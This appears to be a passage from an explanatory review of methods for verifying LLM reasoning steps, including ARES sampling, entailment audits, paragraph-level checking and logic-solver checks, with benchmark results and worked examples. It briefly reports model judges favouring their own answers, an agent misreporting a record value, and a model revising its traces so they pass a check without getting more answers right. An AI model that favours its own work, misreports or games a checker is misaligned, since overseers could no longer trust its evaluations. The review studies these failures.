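PARC requires a yes-or-no judgment on every step, but many claims in ordinary reasoning are only probable. In the earlier example, the claim that Sarah is going for an evening run scored 0.85, based on her running shoes and her stretching. If the next claim is that she will get home after dark, the checker has to decide whether to assume that she is going for the run. ARES assumes it in a share of its trials proportional to the support for it.

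The method gets its scores from an entailment model, written E(P, H), where P is the set of premises and H is the claim. For the entailment model, You et al. used a language model. In one version, it chose one of seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which the researchers converted to numbers (1.0 for "very likely", 0.8 for "likely" and so on).

Suppose a trace has n base claims, C₁ to Cₙ, followed by m derived claims. Let α be a list recording which of the claims so far the checker has kept, and let C(α) be the kept claims. Each base claim Cᵢ has a given probability pᵢ of being sound. Before the checker reaches the derived claims, the probability of α is the product of pᵢ for every base claim kept and 1 − pᵢ for every one dropped.

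ARES then takes the derived claims in order. For the k-th one, each existing α splits in two:

Pr(α, new claim kept) = Pr(α) × E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)

Pr(α, new claim dropped) = Pr(α) × [1 − E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)]

(The paper's formula shows only the first line, but its algorithm uses both.) The score of the k-th derived claim, τₖ, is its average support over every possible α, weighted by probability:

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)

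If the facts about Sarah are certain, the claim about her evening run scores 0.85. If the claim that she will get home after dark has a support of 0.8 when the checker keeps the claim about the run and 0.4 when it doesn't, its score is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.74. A checker that always kept the previous claim would give it 0.8, and one that used only the original facts would give it 0.4.

In the clinic example, the miscopied June figure should score close to 0, so the checker would nearly always drop it. It would then compare "visits rose by 60" with the source and the May figure, which imply a rise of 30, and score that step close to 0 too. ARES therefore doesn't need a list of premises or a graph search. But unlike PARC, it does not record whether a bad step contains a new error or carries over an earlier one.

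### What the number of samples guarantees

The number of possible lists doubles with every claim, so calculating the exact score soon becomes impractical. ARES estimates it by running many trials. In each trial, it keeps or drops the base claims at random according to their probabilities. It then works through the derived claims, scoring each against the claims kept so far and keeping it with a probability equal to that score. After N trials, the estimate for a claim is the average of its N scores:

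τ̂ₖ = (1/N) × [E(C(α⁽¹⁾), Cₙ₊ₖ) + … + E(C(α⁽ᴺ⁾), Cₙ₊ₖ)]

Here α⁽¹⁾ is the list from the first trial, and so on. You and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates are within ε of the exact scores provided that

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality: the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The probability that at least one of m such averages is off by that much is therefore at most 2me^(−2Nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for N gives the bound.

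For a trace with 10 derived steps, a tolerance ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, 2m/δ is 400. Its natural logarithm is about 5.99, and dividing that by 0.02 gives 299.6, so ARES needs 300 trials. Each trial scores 10 steps, so checking one short argument can take up to 3,000 calls to the entailment model.

Longer arguments need only slightly more trials, and a 20-step argument would take 335. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 has a larger effect, raising the number for the 10-step trace to 1,199.

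A program usually needs fewer samples than the theoretical number because it can reuse a score whenever the same premises and claim recur. You et al. used between 3 and 31 per cent of that number in their experiments. When they also loosened the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.4, with δ at 0.1, the requirement for 10 steps fell from 265 samples to 17. Accuracy hardly changed on synthetic chains of that length, but it fell by 4.5 points on PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning.

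The theorem covers only the difference between the estimate and the score that ARES would reach with unlimited trials, using the same entailment model. This is a narrower guarantee than the paper's phrase "certified statistical guarantees of its soundness" might suggest. If the entailment model always gives a false step full support, the estimate and the exact score are both 1, and the theorem still holds. The theorem also takes the probabilities of the base claims as given. It does not cover the cut-off below which a step counts as an error, which the researchers chose using labelled examples.

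You et al. acknowledge that ARES depends on the quality of its entailment model. Newer models can still judge entailment inconsistently. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' proofs with their own judgements about individual entailments. A randomly chosen proof from GPT-5.2, the most consistent model tested, had a nearly 40 per cent chance of conflicting with the model's own judgements. When a proof and a judgement conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict does not show which. Running more trials with such a model would measure its judgements more precisely without correcting them.

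### Where ARES helps

Weiqiu You and colleagues compared ARES with an LLM judge that scored all the steps at once and with a simpler entailment check that treated every previous step as correct. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for good steps and bad steps so that both count equally.

| Test | Entailment model or judge | ARES | Trust every previous step | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
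| PRMBench | GPT-4o mini | 64.0% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| DeltaBench (long traces) | GPT-4o mini | 70.8% | 69.9% | 38.1% |
| DeltaBench (long traces) | Qwen3-4B | 49.8% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic logic) | GPT-4o mini | 90.3% | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic logic) | Qwen3-4B | 72.3% | 48.0% | 50.2% |

ARES did best on ClaimTrees, which the researchers designed to contain inherited errors. Each problem supplies rules such as "from AZ, derive DG", and the trace applies them one after another. The researchers remove one rule, so the step that needs it and every later step lack support. In one example, the model invents a rule from AZ to SG, then correctly applies a real rule from SG to C6. The LLM judge rejected the first step but accepted the second. ARES rejected the second step too, because it had already dropped SG.

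ARES's advantage over the judge grew with the length of the chain. With GPT-4o mini, the judge's score fell from 80.3 per cent on the shortest chains to 38.5 per cent on the longest, which had 50 steps, while ARES still scored 89.0 per cent on those. The two did about equally well when no other steps relied on the inserted bad ones.

The way datasets treat inherited errors helps to explain the results on PRMBench, where ARES tied with the judge using GPT-4o mini and lost to it using Qwen3-4B. The ARES paper's text ranks ARES first with GPT-4o mini, but its table puts the judge 0.3 points ahead, well within the margin of error. According to the paper, inherited errors are less common in natural datasets, and annotators do not always mark them. If the reference labels treat an inherited error as a good step, a checker loses points for catching it.

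The large gap on DeltaBench is also weaker evidence than it looks. The judge sometimes returned more or fewer scores than there were steps to assess, and it did no better than labeling nearly every step the same way. Checking the steps one at a time, while assuming all the earlier ones were correct, scored within a point of ARES. So most of the improvement came from splitting up the task, and very little from sampling.

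The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the entailment model with a process reward model, which is trained to score reasoning steps. On PRMBench, the reward model scored 74.9 per cent alone and 73.6 per cent with ARES. On synthetic chains of 10 steps, ARES raised the score from 59.4 to 73.3 per cent.

### How much text to check at once

PARC and ARES both depend on the text being divided into steps of a sensible size. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes that size adjustable. Its checker can assess a single calculation or a whole paragraph at a time, and it stops at the first step it rejects.

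They used the smallest units for an arithmetic exercise in which a model starts with a row of numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, and repeats until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 per cent when it read the whole calculation at once and 98.1 per cent when it checked each addition separately. (The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the flawless solutions that the checker passes, and the flawed ones in which it correctly names the first wrong step.)

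Checking an argument in small steps also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejected 3 per cent of correct steps, and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 43 per cent of flawless 28-step solutions.

For ordinary written solutions, the researchers had the checker judge one paragraph at a time, along with all the paragraphs that had already passed. One problem asks for the cost of snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs but then assigns a pair of snowshoes to each leg, giving $288 instead of $144. The checker accepted this when given the whole solution but detected the mistake when judging that paragraph.

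This approach scored 78.1 per cent on the school problems in ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 70.0 per cent for PARC. Fang and colleagues argue that extracting exact premises from loose prose is too fragile. Their comparison can't show whether that is true, because they changed both the size of the unit and the amount of context, and took PARC's figures from public replies to its reviewers. Checking by paragraph also cost 3.6 times as much money as a single reading on the school problems, and checking every addition cost 9.5 times as much on the arithmetic exercise.

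### Later tests

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the tests are now too easy for newer ones. *OPV* (2025) found that most models trained for long reasoning could tell whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, with F1 scores above 90 per cent. Most of the open models still found it harder to locate the error. The solutions in ProcessBench come from models not trained for long reasoning, which tend to make more elementary mistakes.

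In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared PARC and Graph of Verification with a judge that read the whole trace. They used 400 school mathematics solutions from ProcessBench and 450 medical traces, and ran the methods on four models, including the more recent DeepSeek-V3.2. They did not test ARES. The scores below combine the paper's accuracy figures as Fang and colleagues' score does.

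| Subject and model | Whole-trace judge | PARC | Graph of Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-32B | 62.6% | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Maths, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 74.3% | 79.1% |
| Maths, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-32B | 30.1% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1% | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.3 70B | 20.6% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
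| Medicine, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% |

PARC's advantage in mathematics largely disappears here. It clearly beat the judge only with the weakest model on that test, and did worse than the judge with two others. Checking by paragraph did better, improving DeepSeek-V3.2's result by nearly seven points. The comparison is imperfect because the judge's mathematics results come from ProcessBench's official figures, while the researchers ran the other methods themselves.

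In medicine, PARC did better than the judge with three of the four models, but every score was low. With Llama 3.3 70B, PARC found the first error in 17.8 per cent of flawed traces, compared with 11.6 per cent for the judge.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the assumption that the reasoning went wrong at the first step a checker rejects. An early diagnosis may look reasonable on the evidence so far and cause an obvious conflict only several steps later. In a strictly deductive argument, this can happen only if the checker has made a mistake, but a diagnosis can be well supported and still be false.

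Their own method therefore checks both whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can properly build on it. If the two checks give different results, it divides the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then shortlists possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the conflict. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this located the first error in 42.2 per cent of the flawed medical traces, compared with 33.8 per cent for Graph of Verification. But it passed only 48.9 per cent of the correct traces, compared with 59.1 per cent for Graph of Verification.

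## Does checking the links beat asking a model to judge?

PARC still asks a model whether each step contains a mistake, so it combines an audit with a judge. Kohli and colleagues separated the two by giving the same four models two jobs. As judges, the models read a whole trace and marked each segment correct or incorrect. As labellers, they labelled one possible link at a time, and a program containing no mathematical or medical knowledge turned the labels into verdicts.

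### From links to verdicts

The audit treats the question, or the patient's case notes, as the first segment of the trace. Every later segment is a claim that needs support. For each claim, the audit forms premise sets of one or two earlier segments. A model then sees one premise set and the claim, with nothing else from the trace, and chooses a label:

- entailment, if the premises establish the claim
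- implied, if they make it a plausible next step but don't establish it
- neutral, if they give it too little support
- contradiction, if the premises and the claim cannot both be true

The "implied" label is there for reasoning such as a doctor's diagnosis, which rarely proves its conclusion.

Allowing pairs of premises adds many questions to the audit. If seven segments follow the case notes, there are 84 possible premise sets, so the labeller may have to answer 84 questions where a judge answers one.

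The program then drops neutral links and sets contradictions aside as evidence against the claim. It also removes pairs that add nothing when one premise already gives strong support. It drops an "implied" link if even the closest premise is three or more segments back, because weak support over that distance may reflect only a shared topic. This distance rule doesn't apply to entailment links.

To decide whether a claim is grounded, the program works backwards from it. One supporting set is enough, but every premise in that set must also be grounded, with every branch ending at the question or the case notes. Computer scientists call this an AND-OR search. If the search finds a complete route, the claim is "supported". If links lead into the claim but none completes a route, it is "unsupported". This is a narrower meaning of the word than in the first clinic table. A claim with no usable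 link leading into it is an "orphan". A contradicted claim also fails.

Here is the audit applied by hand to the clinic trace.

| Step | Best available link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. May had 120 patients. | The source entails it. | supported |
| 2. June had 180 patients. | The source contradicts it. | contradicted |
| 3. So visits rose by 60. | Steps 1 and 2 together entail it, but step 2 is not grounded. | unsupported |
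| 4. So the new booking system works. | Step 3 is neutral. | orphan |

(A labeller that compared step 3 directly with the source should find a contradiction there too.)

The verdict on step 4 depends on one label. A more lenient labeller might decide that a rise in visits makes it plausible that the booking system works, and call the link "implied". Step 4 would then be unsupported instead of an orphan. If the model had also copied the June figure correctly, step 3 would be grounded and the claim about the booking system would pass the audit.

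### The same models in two jobs

The mathematical traces came from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 solutions that leading models wrote to 80 recent competition problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier error. Kohli and colleagues used 100 of these solutions, with 916 segments.

The medical test used UroReason, a benchmark built for the study from 40 real cases in children's urology. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next step for each patient and explained why. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of these explanations. They marked 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, which meant vague, incomplete or only partly true. A good checker should flag the 145 incorrect or uncertain segments.

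The table gives the balanced score of sensitivity and specificity, which papers call balanced F1.

| Model | Maths, as judge | Maths, in audit | Medicine, as judge | Medicine, in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.340 | 0.577 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.531 | 0.676 | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.465 | 0.600 | 0.079 | 0.549 |

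On the medical cases, every model did far better in the audit than as a judge. Qwen3-30B was almost useless as a judge, with a specificity of 0.041. On mathematics, the audit helped the two weaker judges, but both GPT-OSS models did better when they judged the steps.

The researchers also tried four other models as judges only. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.724, ahead of every audit. On the medical cases, the best audit scored 0.577, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 mini at 0.568 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.560. With only 305 segments, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

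### More discerning, or only stricter?

Pandit and colleagues note that a checker that tosses a coin for each segment gets a balanced score of 0.5. All four models scored lower than that when judging the medical cases. The measure heavily penalises a checker that favours one verdict, so the score can rise a lot without the checker becoming much better at telling good segments from bad ones.

Converting the published rates into numbers of segments makes this easier to see.

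| Checker on the medical cases | Good segments accepted (of 160) | Problem segments flagged (of 145) | Share of accepted segments that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, as judge | 153 | 6 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, in audit | 95 | 74 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, as judge | 152 | 30 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, in audit | 84 | 93 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, as judge | 131 | 63 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge | 144 | 59 | 63% |

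The audit catches many more problem segments, but it also rejects between 41 and 48 per cent of the good medical segments, depending on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, a physician would have to review 169 flagged segments and would find nothing wrong with 76 of them. The segments that pass are good about as often as the ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts, and there are far fewer of them. The audit is the better choice only if missing a problem matters much more than wasting a reviewer's time.

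Part of its lead comes from the choice of measure. If a user overturned a random quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptances, its sensitivity would fall on average from 0.900 to 0.675 and its specificity would rise from 0.407 to 0.555. Its balanced score would rise from 0.560 to 0.609, well above the best audit's, even though random changes add no information about the patients.

A plain average of sensitivity and specificity does not favor judges whose two rates are close. By that measure, the audit raised Qwen3-30B from 0.499, about chance, to 0.552, and GPT-OSS-20B from 0.539 to 0.575. It made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-120B and lowered Gemma 4 from 0.608 to 0.563. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.654. The audit seems to make the worst judges more discerning, but by much less than the jump from 0.079 to 0.549 suggests.

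Other ways of making a judge stricter take less work. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, did it by adjusting a model's internal state at the paragraph breaks in its written checks. When they applied the same adjustment everywhere, the model caught more errors but also rejected more correct work. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Naik and colleagues used one of their prompts to tell models to grade strictly, step by step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones.

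The instructions may also have made the medical judges too lenient. They told the judges to fail a step that was clinically inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted by the case or illogical, but did not mention vague or partly true statements, which account for 71 of the 145 problem segments.

### Support is not correctness

The physicians labelled whether each segment was clinically right and safe to trust, while the audit measures whether the trace supports it. Kohli and colleagues say the audit's verdicts are not claims about factual correctness, but they have only the physicians' labels to score them against. The test is therefore indirect, and the audit is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the physicians.

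In one case, a boy returned after a spell of testicular pain. He had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The audit accepted a statement that the pain suggested a "benign vascular or mechanical cause", which the physicians found too vague. It flagged a statement they considered correct, that an emergency was unlikely. It also flagged advice to reassure the family and monitor the boy, and advice to do no further imaging. The physicians rejected both pieces of advice. He needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testis.

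The audit judged both pieces of advice correctly, but it had no information about ultrasound. The premises for reassuring the family were the varicocele and the statement that an emergency was unlikely. The audit rejected the advice because it had marked that statement as an orphan. The statement was correct, however, and under the search rules, accepting it would have meant accepting the bad advice too.

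The labelling instructions probably explain some of the good segments the audit rejects. They tell the model to use only the premise set. Doctors constantly rely on textbook knowledge that isn't in the case notes, and the model may label a claim neutral if it needs such knowledge. PARC avoids this problem in mathematics by including general principles in step 0. To test the audit directly, physicians would have to label whether each segment follows from the notes and the earlier segments, given ordinary medical knowledge, which UroReason doesn't record.

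### Broken chains and unanchored claims

The audit labelled a larger share of segments as orphans in medicine than in mathematics, and a smaller share as unsupported. Orphans made up 26 to 32 per cent of segments in mathematics, depending on the labelling model, and 38 to 46 per cent in medicine. Unsupported segments made up 23 to 33 per cent in mathematics and 6 to 10 per cent in medicine.

Kohli and colleagues conclude that mathematical and clinical reasoning fail differently. In a mathematical argument, the faulty step usually has premises, but one of them traces back to an unsupported claim. A clinical explanation more often introduces a plausible hypothesis or recommendation without connecting it to anything. The same pattern appeared with all four labelling models, so it is not specific to one of them.

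The difference between the medical and mathematical results may still be partly a product of the method. The percentages cover every segment the audit flagged, including the many good ones. Medical links are also more often "implied" than entailed, and the pruning rule applies only to implied links. The case notes are always the first segment, so from the third claim onward they are at least three segments away, and the rule removes any weak link that runs from the notes alone. A later claim that the notes make plausible can therefore become an orphan unless it also depends on a nearby segment. In addition, leading models wrote the mathematical traces and a very small model wrote the medical ones, so a fairer comparison would have the same model write both.

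### What sways a judge

An audit could still be worthwhile if it avoided whatever misleads judges, such as fluent explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, changing only the explanation that came with each answer. The judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers presented without an explanation and 28.6 per cent of the same answers presented with a chain of thought.

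Arguments written with dozens of persuasion techniques had no more effect on the judges than a plain justification. Generic filler did not make them more lenient, which suggests they were responding to apparent support for the particular answer. When an explanation was present, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so they had lowered their threshold for acceptance, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected slightly more wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

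Judges also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the bias. Removing the marking criteria had little effect. The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' views, so the results show that models rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judges are right.

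Qwen3-30B was very lenient with medical traces written by a smaller Qwen model, but general leniency is enough to explain that. It was also the most lenient of the four models on mathematics, where no Qwen model had written the solutions.

Answer length also matters, though not always in the same direction. In the same medical rankings, an answer twice as long tended to place 1.31 positions higher. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

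Some of a judge's failures come more from missing evidence than from bias. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted single errors in copies of correct runs by AI agents that work with patient records. An agent might skip a required blood test, for example, and still give the same final answer. Six judges that saw only the final answer could not detect such errors, yet they flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs. When they could see the agent's actions and the actual record, they detected most of the errors and flagged only 7 per cent of the correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their performance overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

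More evidence does not always help, because some defects are hard to define. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges performed close to chance at identifying medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete. Examples and more detailed criteria changed how strict the judges were, but not how well they distinguished incomplete answers from complete ones. UroReason's "uncertain" label covers incomplete statements, among other things, so the difficulty of recognizing incompleteness may be another reason its judges did so badly.

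An audit that checks links one at a time removes some of these influences, because the labeller never sees the whole fluent explanation or knows where the argument is heading. But the labeller is still a language model reading sentences that another model wrote, and Kohli and colleagues did not test whether it is less easily swayed.

### Stronger judges and fuller audits

The judges in Kohli and colleagues' experiment had little space for reasoning because each response was limited to 4,096 tokens (fragments of text). Judges do better with more. On the full Hard2Verify benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B's balanced score rose from 0.615 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.746 at its highest. GPT-5 reached 0.858, while the weakest judges scored below 0.25 because they accepted nearly every step. Kohli and colleagues used only half of the solutions, on which GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.684 as a judge and 0.633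 in their audit.

Strong judges are still unreliable on harder material. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 university- and doctoral-level proofs, chosen partly because an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts on them. GPT-5.5 had a balanced score of 0.760 for its verdicts alone. The score fell to 0.649 when its reasons also had to match the experts', because it had rejected many flawed proofs without identifying the flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 38 per cent of the invalid ones, the same imbalance as the medical judges.

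The evidence is better for audits that give the checker the argument as well as the premises and conclusion. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checks whether each argument works, assuming that any earlier results it uses are correct. Kohli and colleagues' labeller, by contrast, is given only the premises and the conclusion, and has to label a true claim neutral if the steps in between are missing.

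On Hard2Verify, this modular check and an ordinary judge were each run eight times with GPT-5.4 mini. Both found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps, but the modular check flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps per proof. On research-level proofs with GPT-5.5, a single run of the modular check found 66 per cent of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54 per cent for the judge. Their false alarm rates were almost the same. That test contained only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors.

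The modular check again did better in a larger test on 100 published mathematics papers with known mistakes, though both methods missed about 40 per cent of the mistakes. Its advantage persisted with stronger models, at least within the GPT-5.4 family.

Some of the benefit came from making the model write out what each module of the proof assumed and was supposed to show, not just from checking the modules separately. When the model rewrote the proof this way and then judged the whole rewritten version in one reading, it still did better than a judge that read the original.

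## How much of a reasoning path can logic software verify?

In the audits described so far, a language model checked whether each link held. Logic software can do this instead, and it gives the same result every time. But it works on formulas, so a person or, more often, a language model first has to translate the reasoning into them. The software cannot check whether that translation is right.

### From sentences to formulas

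*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to translate each step of a trace into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks the step against the formulas accepted so far.

The solver first checks whether the step contradicts the accepted formulas. If it does, the step fails. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the negation of the step contradicts them. If it does, the accepted formulas entail the step, and it passes.

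Often the accepted formulas neither contradict nor entail the step, because the writer left out something that readers take for granted. A language model then proposes the missing premises from the question, the source documents or common sense, and translates them into logic. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and runs the solver again. If the step still does not follow, it reports the step as "ungrounded". If the model cannot express a step in logic after several attempts, VeriCoT reports it as "untranslatable".

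The paper's example asks whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

| Step | Premise the model supplies | Why the step then follows |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | the same facts, from the question | The premise and the step are identical. |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year (common sense). | 2023 − 2005 = 18 |
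| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies (from the document). | Anyone of 18 or under is under 21. |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | none | The earlier steps entail it. |

In logical form, the second step is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. Its premise is the rule that age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) for every person x and year y.

According to the paper, the solver would have found a contradiction if the trace had put Charlie at 15 or under, but with these formulas it would not. The rule sets only an upper limit on age, so it allows someone born in 2005 to be ten years old in 2023. The altered step would still fail, but for lack of support. The researchers presumably meant that age roughly equals the difference between the years, but their formula is weaker than that.

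The solver also cannot tell whether a premise is true. A model could make almost any step pass by proposing the premise "if everything so far is true, then this step is true". In the clinic example, "if visits rise by half, the new booking system works" would make step 4 follow from step 3. Checking the premises therefore still requires a judgement of their content, and VeriCoT can use an LLM judge for this. The judge assesses whether a premise attributed to a document really comes from it, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable. On questions about tax law, it accepted 93.5 per cent of the premises from documents and 83.9 per cent of the common-sense ones.

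### What a pass adds

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The questions came from ProofWriter (artificial logic puzzles), BioASQ (biomedicine) and SARA (tax law). The table's last column is calculated from the other three.

| Questions | Traces that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers overall | Right answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
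| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | about 79% |

A pass is informative on the logic puzzles, but on BioASQ it justifies raising confidence in the answer by only about three percentage points, from 81.4 to 84.3 per cent. A failure should lower confidence by even less. Most traces fail on each of the three sets, and most of the failed traces still reach a right answer.

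These figures don't measure how many of the passing traces were sound, because the researchers scored the verdicts against the answers, not the derivations. Some of the failures probably involved good reasoning that the model could not translate or complete.

Nearly all the passes depended on premises that the model supplied. Without those premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3 per cent on ProofWriter, 2.9 per cent on BioASQ and 0.6 per cent on SARA. Ordinary reasoning leaves so many premises unstated that a strict logical check of the written text alone rejects almost all of it.

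The researchers also showed the model its errors and asked it to revise. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent. The model had become better at writing traces that pass, but not at solving the puzzles. On the other two sets, accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

### Software for the sums, a model for the rest

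Software can verify more of the reasoning when it contains calculations. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite a trace as a kind of program in which every step has a type.

| Type of step | What it must contain | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | a premise from the problem | a language model |
| Compute | a formula and the values it produces | software |
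| Deduce | premises, a claim and a named rule, such as "if x = y and y = z, then x = z" | a language model |
| Conclude | the final answer | a language model |

Software checks the structure of a reasoning trace before anything evaluates its content. Each step must have the parts its type requires and may rely only on facts from the problem or on earlier steps. If step 4 cites step 7, the trace fails regardless of what either step is about.

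The next check is whether the reasoning meets the problem's conditions. In one test, a model had to plan a robot's route across a grid. A rule against entering a certain square applied at every step, while the requirement to reach the target applied only at the end. Software tests the conditions that the translation expresses as formulas, and a language model judges the rest.

Zhong and colleagues worried that translation would hide the trace's mistakes. If the robot's route crosses the forbidden square, a model that has read the route may leave the rule out of its translation, and the route will then pass. So they use one model call to list the facts, assumptions and conditions from the question alone, and a second to translate the trace using that list. But the second call's instructions also tell the model to add any further assumptions it finds in the trace, so the separation protects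 better against missing rules than against invented assumptions that help the trace pass.

When a check fails, VeryTrace sends the error back to the original model for repair, up to five times. The results below therefore measure checking and repair together. They are for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which also did the translating and auditing. The comparison method, Chain-of-Verification, has a model write questions to test its own draft.

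| Test | Model alone | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The planning result is impressive. On the AIME set, which has only 30 problems, VeryTrace got two more right than the model alone and one more than the rival. On family relationships, it did no better than the rival. Software carried out 80.7 per cent of the computation checks on AIME but only 2.8 per cent on the family stories, where nearly everything depends on what words such as "aunt" imply.

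The researchers then replaced the software checks with a language model. Accuracy on AIME fell to 83.3 per cent, the same as with no checking. It fell by seven points on medium-sized planning problems and five on large ones, but rose by a point on small ones. Removing the blind reading of the question had a less consistent effect. Accuracy fell from 94.7 to 88.4 per cent on small planning problems and by one problem on AIME, but rose from 69.3 to 70.7 per cent on the stories.

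When used only as a checker on school mathematics problems from ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7 per cent of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of good ones. Exact arithmetic cannot prevent all such errors. In the snowshoe problem from an earlier section, software would confirm that 24 × 12 = 288, even though the solution wrongly buys a pair of snowshoes for every leg.

### Auditing a trace that cannot run

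An audit can use the structure of a reasoning trace even when no software can execute the trace. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a format that looks like Python. Each step has a name from a short list, such as "evaluate_rule", with its inputs and outputs marked. An ordinary program can search the trace but can't execute it, because the inputs and outputs can be any text.

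One test used medical scores, which a doctor calculates by going through a list of rules and adding up points. The model first lists the rules and should then evaluate each one, so an auditor can compare the number of evaluations with the number of rules. The two numbers differed in 14.0 per cent of traces, and only 21 per cent of those traces ended in the right answer, compared with 47 per cent of the others. The model added up the points wrongly in 20.3 per cent of traces, and 26 per cent of those ended in the right answer, compared with 48 per cent of the others.

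These checks take little computation and find real faults, but a faulty trace can easily pass them. Even a trace with the correct number of evaluations was more likely to be wrong than right, because counting steps doesn't detect that the model took the wrong blood pressure from the patient's notes. Somebody also has to write the checks for each task by hand.

Some faults in a reasoning trace don't affect the answer. On a second set of tasks, which used formulas instead of rules, 49 per cent of traces contained inexact arithmetic, yet their answers were right as often as those of the other traces. The benchmark accepts answers within a margin of error, while the audit required exact equality.

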